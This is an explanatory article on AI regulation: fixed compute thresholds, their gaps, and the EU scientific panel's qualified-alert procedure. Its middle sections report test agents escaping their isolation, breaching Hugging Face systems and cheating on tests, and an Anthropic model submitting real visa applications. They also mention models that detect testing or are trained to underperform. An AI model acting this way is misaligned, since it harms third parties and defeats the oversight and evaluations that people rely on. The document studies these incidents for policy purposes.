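# Expert-triggered escalation for AI models that fixed thresholds miss

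## What is expert-triggered escalation?

Expert-triggered escalation is a procedure that lets qualified people report an AI model to the authorities when they judge that it may be dangerous, although no automatic rule has singled it out. It supplements the more common approach in AI regulation, in which lawmakers set a measurable threshold in advance and every model that crosses it faces extra duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both. It presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act also creates a panel of scientists who can send a "qualified alert" about a model on either side of the threshold to the AI Office, the part of the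 European Commission that enforces these rules.

Such a panel matters most when a dangerous model falls below the fixed threshold and someone has noticed the danger. Whether the warning has any effect depends on procedural details, which differ a good deal between AI and the older fields that have faced the same problem.

### Basic terms

A fixed threshold is a measurable line, set in advance, that automatically triggers duties or scrutiny when crossed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value. The quantity can describe the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of development, the model itself (such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities) or the model's impact (such as its number of commercial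 users). Most AI thresholds have used a measure of cost called training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which regulators count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Fixed thresholds are also common outside AI. For example, US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face heightened supervision, and US law limits lead in the accessible parts of young children's products to 100 parts per million.

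An expert flag is a formal statement by qualified people that a system may be dangerous. They make it on their own judgement, not because a threshold was crossed. It may rest on measurements, but nobody agreed beforehand that those measurements would be enough, so the experts have to give reasons.

Escalation is how a concern gets from the person who notices it to a body that can act on it. It can fail even when detection succeeds. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight escalation criteria of their own design on ten AI incidents. In one incident, OpenAI's internal systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The criteria also failed to escalate this incident, sorting it into the "discard" category because AI was a possible means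 of detecting the harm and not a cause of it.

A miss is a failure to flag a dangerous system, and a false alarm is a flag on a safe one. Both terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. *Beyond detection rate* describes an observer who receives evidence of varying strength and answers "signal present" whenever the evidence exceeds some criterion. Because weak signals and strong noise overlap, a stricter criterion produces more misses and a looser one produces more false alarms, so reducing both at once requires better evidence.

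Suppose a regulator oversees 1,010 models, 10 of them dangerous, and a threshold flags 8 of the dangerous models and 50 safe ones. Lowering the threshold might catch a ninth dangerous model but would raise the number of false alarms from 50 to 200. Experts could instead search the 952 models below the original threshold for the 2 it missed, using evidence that the threshold ignores. If they found both but wrongly flagged 1% of the safe models, they would raise nearly ten false alarms for two correct flags. Because dangerous models below the threshold are presumably rare, even a careful panel should expect many of its flags to be wrong.

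### The case for fixed thresholds

Fixed thresholds are cheap to apply, predictable and hard to dispute. The first two advantages follow from an economic argument that predates AI regulation. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) compares two ways of keeping hazardous substances out of the water supply. Lawmakers can publish a list of banned substances (a rule), or they can forbid the release of anything hazardous and let a court decide afterwards what that covers (a standard). The list costs more to write, because someone must first study which substances are dangerous, but it is then cheaper for companies and courts to use, because they only have to consult it. Companies are also more likely to obey a norm they can look up.

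On Kaplow's account, rules suit frequent and similar activities, because a rule is written once and saves work each time it is applied. Standards suit behaviour so varied that any particular scenario is rare. For AI, this argument seems to favour having both rules and standards. Sorting many models into those that need attention and those that do not is repetitive, so it suits a rule. A standard, which leaves the judgement until later, suits the unusual model that is dangerous for an unusual reason.

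Kaplow also warns that open-ended judgement is not necessarily more accurate than a detailed rule. People who apply a standard have limited time and consider far less than everything relevant, and the rule may reflect more study than they could manage. A panel that meets a few times a year and sees little of a model could easily do worse than a well-chosen threshold.

The third advantage, being hard to argue with, depends on who can check the number. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI law in New York that let companies determine whether it applied to them, and warn that this can lead to widespread "null compliance". By contrast, Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and that outside parties, such as the companies that rent out computing power, can verify it without learning proprietary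 details. A regulator who relies on such a figure does not have to defend an opinion about one company's product.

### How a line can be wrong about a particular case

The features that make a threshold convenient also make it crude. Bommasani and colleagues give two reasons. First, most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides cases into two groups, so two nearly identical models can fall under different rules. Second, a threshold has to use something measurable, even where nobody can fully measure the underlying risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that a low threshold will include models that pose little risk and a high one will miss some that pose a lot. They want regulators to use the threshold as a first filter and then examine the models it catches more closely.

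A threshold based on harm may also apply too late or not at all. Gomez and colleagues discuss California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, which sets one threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured and another at more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyber breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm could fall below both. They also criticise how the law treats the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The theft counts as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage, which the developer may have no way of detecting.

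Better numbers would help with some of this, but not all of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, notes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general tests. A regulator could add a threshold for that area, but only after someone had recognised the danger. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on compute thresholds in the meantime. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support them if regulators execute them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only in combination with measures that track risk more closely. Each of these approaches would still need a way to handle exceptions.

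### The six parts of a mechanism

Any mechanism for handling such exceptions must specify who may flag a model, what evidence they need, what access they get, whom they report to, what response must follow and how quickly, and what protects them.

The choice of who may flag a model affects how much work it takes to process the flags. Bommasani and colleagues discuss this for adverse event reporting systems, which collect reports of harm from products already in use. In these systems, businesses typically have to report and members of the public may, and the operator must weigh the reliability of reports against the labour of processing them. A small panel of experts should send fewer and better reports, but somebody has to choose the experts and decide whether one of them can raise a flag alone or needs others to agree.

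Bommasani and colleagues recommend that reporting systems begin with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made useful reports hard to find. This is sensible advice for a system that receives reports from thousands of companies and users, but it fits expert flags less well, since the main reason to consult experts is to find dangers that nobody defined in advance.

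Giving experts access to information may be the most difficult part of expert-triggered escalation. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which, for most types of AI incident, almost no one but the developer can see a hazard before it causes harm, and developers have the least institutional incentive to report one. Outsiders who might judge the harm cannot see the event that triggered it. Experts who depend on published material will therefore tend to learn of a problem late, and a right to flag problems is of little use to them without some right to see unpublished information.

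The recipient of a flag could be a company's board or a government office, and it needs the power and staff to act. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing the US cybersecurity agency's mandatory incident reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years. The response to a flag can range from a request for documents to a ban. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter that urges EU leaders to use the full range of measures available under the AI Act, including model evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The recipient also needs a deadline for responding, because a company can release a model while the recipient is still deciding whether to review the flag.

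Protection covers both employees who report from inside a company and outside experts who might lose work, access or reputation. Many existing whistleblower protections focus on violations of the law, according to Bommasani and colleagues. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so people who report the breach may not be protected. In aviation, by contrast, NASA runs a confidential system for safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

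### Three ways to involve experts

Experts can have very different amounts of formal power in such a mechanism. In the weakest arrangement, they advise only when asked. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the work of the EU's scientific panel, lets national authorities that check AI products on the market request the panel's help. Such advice can be excellent, but an authority will request it only if someone there already suspects a danger.

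Experts have more freedom when they may raise a matter themselves. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's page *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, works either on request or on its own initiative, so it doesn't have to wait for an official to suspect a problem. But a right to speak doesn't by itself oblige anyone to reply, and a busy authority can ignore an unwelcome warning.

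In the strongest arrangement, someone has a duty to act when they receive a flag. That duty may only be to make a decision. When the EU panel sends a qualified alert, the AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to take measures, and it may decide to take none. A law could go further and suspend a model's release until the authority had ruled, which would give the experts much more power and make each false alarm much more disruptive.

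A single body can work in more than one of these ways. The EU panel can prepare alerts on its own initiative, but it also supports the AI Office's inquiries. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, in autumn 2026 the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had breached containment. Experience contributing to an inquiry that officials are already conducting is little evidence of how starting one would go.

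### AI, pathogens and medicines

In AI, the main examples are the EU's scientific panel and the AI safety institutes. The institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced models. Both the panel and the institutes can find dangerous models that fixed thresholds miss.

Governments keep lists of dangerous microbes and toxins and impose special rules on laboratories that handle them. Review boards also examine proposed experiments, because work on an unlisted microbe could make it more infectious or deadly.

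Drug regulators approve medicines after trials that are usually too small to reveal rare harms. Doctors, patients and manufacturers then report suspected side effects to the regulators, who look for safety signals. A safety signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm and that deserves investigation.

These cases are comparable because in each one a formal check comes first and is known to be incomplete. A drug has been licensed, a microbe is not on the list, or a model is below the threshold, but someone with relevant knowledge still sees cause for concern. That person usually cannot stop the activity and must persuade an authority that can to act before the evidence is conclusive.

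The comparison with medicines has one large weakness. Each patient who takes a drug provides a separate observation, one patient's bad reaction does not injure the next, and the drug itself does not change. Regulators can therefore wait for more reports, compare the rate of an illness among users with the rate among other people, and withdraw the drug if they have to. A flaw in a model, however, is present in every identical copy, so thousands of people could exploit it on the day that someone publishes the method. The developer may also alter the model the following week, which leaves experts with evidence about a version that nobody uses any more. If the developer has published the weights, no authority can recall all the copies, and in this respect a model is closer to a pathogen that multiplies after it escapes.

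Copying does help people who raise a flag, because other testers can try to repeat their finding on an identical copy of the model. If they succeed, a single demonstration that the model gives usable help with a weapon can be strong evidence, whereas one patient's illness proves little about a drug because the patient might have fallen ill anyway. Once testers have repeated the demonstration, waiting for many more cases would add risk without adding much knowledge.

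Some AI harms still resemble drug side effects. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation can show whether ChatGPT contributed to that figure. Investigators would have to track rates across a large population over time, much as drug regulators do. The medical model therefore works fairly well for gradual harms like these, but it is a poor guide to sudden harms, where the first confirmed case could be a catastrophe.

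## How can a dangerous model pass under fixed thresholds?

A dangerous model can pass under a fixed threshold because the threshold measures something other than the danger, or because it takes effect only after the danger has appeared. The thresholds now in law have both problems. Most measure training compute, which doesn't reflect how people will later run, shrink or equip a model, and some of the duties they trigger begin only when a company puts the model on the market.

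### The thresholds now in law

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is in force. The United States had a federal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, above which developers had to report to the government, but President Trump revoked the executive order that contained it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models after training, finds that neither rule attached any duty to the computation used to run a model.

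Several US states have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, which took more than 10^26 operations to train, and puts extra duties on their developers if gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10^26 figure with a second test, computing costs above $100 million. The final version follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and uses the same $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed these amendments in March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier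 AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress could override all of these state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to do so. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would also displace state laws but would let the federal government stop a release. California's SB 53 was still in force in mid-November 2026. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that California law sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A company whose model crosses California's threshold mainly has to publish its safety framework and report critical incidents.

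The revenue test creates another gap because it measures the company, not the model. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing yet could use far more than 10^26 operations to train a model and still avoid the heavier duties.

### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running the model takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

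Take a model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 27% of the EU threshold and less than 3% of the Californian one. The developer could train the same model on about 55 trillion tokens, or train a model of about 110 billion parameters on the same data, before reaching 10^25.

The formula leaves out computation spent outside the main training run, such as later fine-tuning. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use. These details matter for a model close to the threshold, but a bigger limitation is that D counts tokens without regard to their content. Fifteen trillion tokens of ordinary web pages give the same C as fifteen trillion that include a large collection of virology papers.

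### More computation at the time of use

Developers can improve a model's answers without more training compute by using more computation during inference, when the model runs. The model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a certain programming task in 2% of attempts. Someone who lets it try 100 times and checks each answer automatically has an 87% chance of getting at least one correct solution, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87).

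Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + 0.7 × log(increase in inference compute)

The logarithms are to base 10, so each unit is a factor of ten. If a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, well above every legal threshold, while its official figure stayed well below them. The 0.7 is approximate. Estimates in the research Ord cites range from 0.5 to 1, which would place this model between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP.

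By the same rule, the 30-billion-parameter model reaches the EU line with about 6.5 times its usual inference compute. Using the ends of the range instead of 0.7 gives about 4 to 14 times. A moderately funded user could afford that for a few important tasks.

Extra inference helps most with tasks where someone can verify the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. When Ord wrote, many techniques stopped improving beyond a certain amount of computation, but that limit was already rising. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Finding flaws in software, one of the main dangers that regulators worry about, is a long, checkable task of the kind that extra inference helps with.

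Adding inference compute to the threshold would be difficult. A training threshold applies to the model itself, but Ord notes that a combined threshold would depend on how each user ran the model, so the same model could be above it for one customer and below it for another. One possible fix he suggests is to keep the existing threshold and add a lower one, perhaps at 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear.

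### Small models with the abilities of large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model acquires some of the larger one's skills without repeating all the computation that produced them. Developers can also compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely. A threshold that counts only the small model's own training run will miss most of the computation behind that model's abilities.

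The original text of New York's law explicitly covered models distilled from frontier models at a computing cost above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. California's law had no such clause, so New York lost this way of reaching small models when it adopted California's definition of covered models.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed evidence on shrinkage. Puri took more than 5,000 openly available language models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of mathematics, reasoning, scientific knowledge and instruction-following. He then tracked the size of the models that had reached each of several score levels by each date, using the 25th percentile of size so that one unusually small model would not decide the result. At the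 35% level, the required size fell roughly tenfold in a year. It also fell at the other levels, and the trend was similar for each test separately.

Puri also estimated how much computing power a criminal would need to run harmful campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. He broke historical cases, including an automated disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum and a business email scam that cost a company millions of dollars, into tasks such as writing posts, making images and cloning voices. He measured each task's load on a common data-centre chip, then ran simulations that varied uncertain quantities such as image resolution and the length of a fake voicemail. Ten of these chips, which sell second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total, provide more computing power than his upper estimate for any of the campaigns.

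The study has important limits, some of which Puri acknowledges. Developers may have tuned their models to do well on these tests, which would exaggerate the progress. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, so the tenfold figure describes the spread of moderate abilities, not the most advanced ones. Puri also measured model size, while the law's threshold is based on training compute. By the 6ND formula, a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data takes the same compute to train, so a smaller model doesn't necessarily fall below the threshold.

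The simulations estimate the cost of producing the material, not whether it would deceive anyone. Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could carry out the campaigns, though he cites an experiment in which a model with only 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. The simulated campaigns involve fraud, disinformation and sexual extortion, which are serious harms, but it is debatable how many of them would amount to systemic risk under the AI Act. The study is therefore good evidence that small models can do harm cheaply, but weaker evidence that they can already cause the catastrophes that compute thresholds are meant to prevent.

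### Tools and agent set-ups

A model can also become more dangerous when someone connects it to other software. A chatbot that can only answer questions about a program might describe a possible flaw and get it wrong. If a developer lets the same model run code, read the error messages, keep notes and try again, it can correct its own mistakes. The surrounding software, often called scaffolding, turns the model into an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps. Ansari argues that the capability of such systems lies in the scaffolding as much as in the model.

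Scaffolding takes almost no training compute, and the people who add it often do not work for the model's developer. A threshold that applies when training ends puts duties on the developer at that moment, but another company may later build an agent around the model that does things the developer never tested. Ansari also cites earlier work on other ways to produce a strong model without a large new training run, such as fine-tuning an existing model, reusing its components or expanding it. A regulator could in principle count the computation that some of these methods add, but only if every later developer kept records and passed them on.

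The set-up can also reduce danger. In its investigation of a serious breach in the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure during one hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they were given the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses.

### Danger before release

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model that was comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol and that it had never intended to release. In an earlier account, OpenAI (2026) explained that it ran the test without its usual protections to measure the models' maximum hacking ability.

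The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got round both restrictions, shared discoveries and searched other organisations' systems for the answers to the test. No person directed these steps. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents mainly responsible had used unusually large amounts of reasoning, so the case also shows how more computation at the time of use can make a model more dangerous.

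An internal team at OpenAI saw some of the forbidden communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. They fixed the faults they had found, and testing resumed. Hugging Face discovered the later intrusion into its own systems and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI came forward five days later.

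A lower compute threshold would not have helped here, because a model on the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably already above the EU threshold. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the model had not reached the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report serious incidents under Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. The AI Office later asked OpenAI for information, but by then the company had made the breach public.

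Küsters's reading is plausible but does not settle every part of the case. OpenAI reported that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, not the unreleased model, also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Duties attached to marketed models might cover that conduct. Internal use may also differ legally from testing. Ansari cites an analysis that finds the Act covers systems a company deploys internally, with narrow exceptions, although nobody has worked out in detail how those duties would operate. A company that used an unreleased model to write its own software might therefore have obligations that it would not have during an evaluation.

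The gap matters because companies run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release, often with safeguards removed. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another incident, in which an Anthropic model under test was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The White House then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and officials began to design a disclosure process. An incident is a better trigger than release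 for problems like this, but it only works after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed.

### What the UN panel found

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, made the Hugging Face case the subject of its first thematic brief. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to a loss of human control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present that summer. Training compute is at best a rough measure of the capability, and it doesn't measure the goal or the environment.

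The panel concluded that the task of governance is shifting from models to agents. Its web summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. The panel's findings explain how a severe loss of control can arise, but the panel did not estimate how likely one is or when it might happen.

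Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and should have paid more attention to ordinary corporate liability. They have a point, since OpenAI had not run its usual monitors on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for. The panel partly agrees with the critics, since it also said that OpenAI's most immediate failure was neglecting basic cybersecurity. But better security would not explain why the agents ignored their restrictions, and the panel is right to treat that as a separate problem.

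### The companies' own capability thresholds

Leading AI companies also set thresholds based on what a model can do. They commit to stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. OpenAI does this through its Preparedness Framework. A capability threshold is a more direct measure of danger than a compute threshold, and a company can apply it before release. After the breach, for example, OpenAI began requiring automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, in all training and testing that involves tools.

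A fixed threshold works only if the test measures the relevant danger. The test in the Hugging Face case measured whether agents could exploit flaws in software, but it was not designed to measure whether they would leave the test environment to do so, or what they could achieve by pooling their work. A low score would have been misleading, because an agent that failed its assigned task could still help others break into a real company. Many of the agents had also cheated to get answers, so a high score could have been misleading too.

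Tests can also miss a danger because they cover the wrong part of a task. A written virology exam may show that a model knows the facts but not whether it can help a novice fix an experiment that keeps failing, which may be the help a would-be attacker needs most. A test that allows only one short attempt will underrate a model that succeeds after a thousand, and a test without tools will underrate a model that someone later turns into an agent. In each case the company can follow its own rules and still not apply the safeguards the model needs.

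Puri adds that tests soon become outdated and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on official tests while keeping its harmful abilities. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The company that sets a capability threshold usually also chooses the tests and interprets the results, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Training compute is a cruder measure but harder to manipulate in these ways.

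### The defence of compute thresholds

Defenders such as Heim and Koessler can accept most of these criticisms of compute thresholds, because they propose the threshold only as a first filter. Ansari, who is much more critical, still considers it a useful way to identify models that may be highly capable. A filter that catches most of the strongest models at little cost is worth having, as long as regulators don't treat every model below the threshold as safe.

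The Hugging Face case partly supports the defenders, because a compute threshold would probably have picked out the right model. Developers can estimate compute in advance, so legislators could make some duties apply at the start of a large training run instead of at release. This would deal with the timing problem without any new measure of danger. A capability test could not trigger duties that early, because there is nothing to test until training has begun.

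Legislators can also revise a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and recommend that policymakers prepare to change the number, and to replace the metric if it stops working. This is a fair reply to the complaint that current thresholds are out of date, but it is a less convincing solution for individual models that a threshold misses, because new legislation may take years.

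The defenders' best argument is against simply lowering the threshold. Puri, a critic of compute thresholds, provides evidence for it. He measured the compute used for ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training recommendation systems, and every example took more than any of his simulated criminal campaigns. The compute used in a single biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. These figures measure a user's total compute, so they are most relevant to limits on the supply of chips and computing power, but they still show that no amount of compute separates harmful work from harmless work.

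Lowering a training threshold would have a similar effect. To catch every model that could perform like a 10^25 FLOP model when run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the EU would have to lower its threshold to about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, by Ord's rule. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens would reach that threshold, and a model of that size can run on a phone. Most such models would stop improving long before they could use that much extra compute, so regulators would have to examine a great many harmless models to find the few that mattered.

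## How does the European Union's scientific panel raise an alert?

Any member of the European Union's scientific panel can start drafting a qualified alert, but the panel can send it to the AI Office only if a majority of all its members (currently 31 of 60) agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to start some kind of inquiry or close the alert. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any qualified alert, so the legal texts are the main guide to how the procedure works.

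Article 68 of the AI Act creates the panel and forbids its members to take instructions from anyone in their work for it. Article 90 governs the panel's alerts, and Articles 51 and 52 determine what the Commission can do about a model below the compute threshold. Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which the Commission adopted in March 2025, sets out the details of voting, deadlines and access to information.

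### The two grounds for an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk. These might be called the risk ground and the classification ground.

If panel members found that a freely available model helps novices write working attacks on hospital software across Europe, they could use the risk ground because they could describe a specific danger. The model's performance on other tasks would not matter. The classification ground would better suit a small model that matches the best models on a wide range of tests, if nobody has yet shown a particular way to cause harm with it.

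Recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose, partly clarify the classification ground. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that may deserve systemic-risk status, in addition to the office's own monitoring. It also mentions models that the Commission did not know about and models whose provider (the company or body that develops a model and makes it available) failed to report them.

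"Reason to suspect" is a modest standard. An alert must describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, but Article 90 does not require a test result, a probability estimate or proof that anyone has been harmed. The panel may include information it gathered on its own initiative.

The alert must also give a point of contact for the provider. This is easy to find for OpenAI or Google, but may be hard to find when an anonymous group has published the weights of a modified model. The AI Office could treat an alert without a contact as incomplete, and its deadline starts only with a complete alert.

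Both grounds apply only to general-purpose models. These models must display significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A program that only designs proteins might help someone make a toxin and still fall outside Article 90. The panel could warn the AI Office about it informally, but probably not through a qualified alert.

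### Designating a model below the compute threshold

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be classified as having systemic risk. Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, gives two routes. Evaluators may establish, with tests and other technical methods, that the model has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such a model. Models above the compute threshold are presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but there is no presumption that models below it lack them.

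The European Commission's *Recital 111* page explains the reasoning behind this arrangement. Legislators saw training compute as one of several approximations of capability and expected the Commission to adjust the threshold over time. They added individual decisions to cover models that fall below the threshold but are equivalent to those above it.

The recital also gives a broader definition of training compute than the 6ND formula, since it includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This goes some way towards covering distilled models. Take the model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which needed 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If a larger model with 200 billion active parameters had written 2 trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, the developer would have to add:

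2 × (200 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The total would rise to 3.5 × 10^24, still only 35% of the threshold. Someone would have to persuade the Commission to designate this model individually.

For that decision the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
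- the training compute, or substitutes such as estimated cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
- the number of registered end-users

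The criteria about size and users would count against designating a small, obscure model, so the case for designating a dangerous one would depend mostly on evaluations. The evaluation criterion is broad. It includes tools and autonomy, so the panel could present results from a model running as an agent. The annex does not mention how much computation people use to run a model, or whether a model tends to ignore restrictions, but an evaluation could measure both. The Commission may update the criteria without new legislation by Parliament and the Council.

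The definition of high-impact capabilities would be harder to apply to a model that is dangerous in only one area. Recital 111 defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model might equal the leading models at finding software flaws but be mediocre at everything else, and the definition doesn't specify whether matching them in one area is enough. The standard also rises whenever the leading models improve. A model that would have qualified in 2025 might not qualify two years later, even though it would be just as able to help an attacker unless defences had improved.

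After designation, the provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it must wait six months and give objective, detailed and new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

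Article 52 requires providers to report a qualifying model within two weeks. This duty depends on the model's high-impact capabilities and not just on its compute, so the provider of a small but exceptionally capable model should report it too. In practice, however, a company has little reason to conclude that its own model qualifies when its compute is below the threshold. An alert from the panel could identify a qualifying model that its provider has not reported.

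Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model after a qualified alert of either kind, but Article 52(4) mentions only alerts on the risk ground, even though the classification ground seems made for this purpose. This gap probably does little harm, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative after reading the alert. Still, a provider might use the gap to contest a designation, and the panel could avoid that argument by citing both grounds whenever the facts support them.

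### From a draft to 31 votes

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, members may begin preparing an alert at any time without permission from officials. They do this work unpaid. The Commission pays members only for serving on a task requested by the AI Office, either as rapporteur (the member who leads the task) or as one of up to two contributors. Most members work in academia, according to the Commission's page on the panel, so they would have to fit an investigation around other jobs.

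This arrangement encourages members to work on questions the AI Office has already thought of, but an alert is most useful when the office has not noticed the problem. A short memo based on someone else's published test might take a weekend. Running a model through thousands of attempts, or repeating an experiment with different tools, would take weeks and probably require money for computing.

The panel can also hold hearings to gather evidence for an alert. At least three members must ask for one, and the chair may then ask the panel's secretariat to organise it. The Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions, so a hearing would be a poor way to discuss an unpatched method for getting weapons advice out of a model. It could help with a gradual harm, such as the effect of chatbots on mental health.

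To issue the alert, the panel needs a simple majority of its members, not of those who vote. The regulation's preamble justifies this by the consequences that an alert could have for a provider. With 60 members the panel needs 31 votes in favour, however many members take part:

| Members voting | Share of voters who must support the alert |
|---|---|
| 60 | 52% |
| 50 | 62% |
| 40 | 78% |
| 35 | 89% |
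| 31 | 100% |

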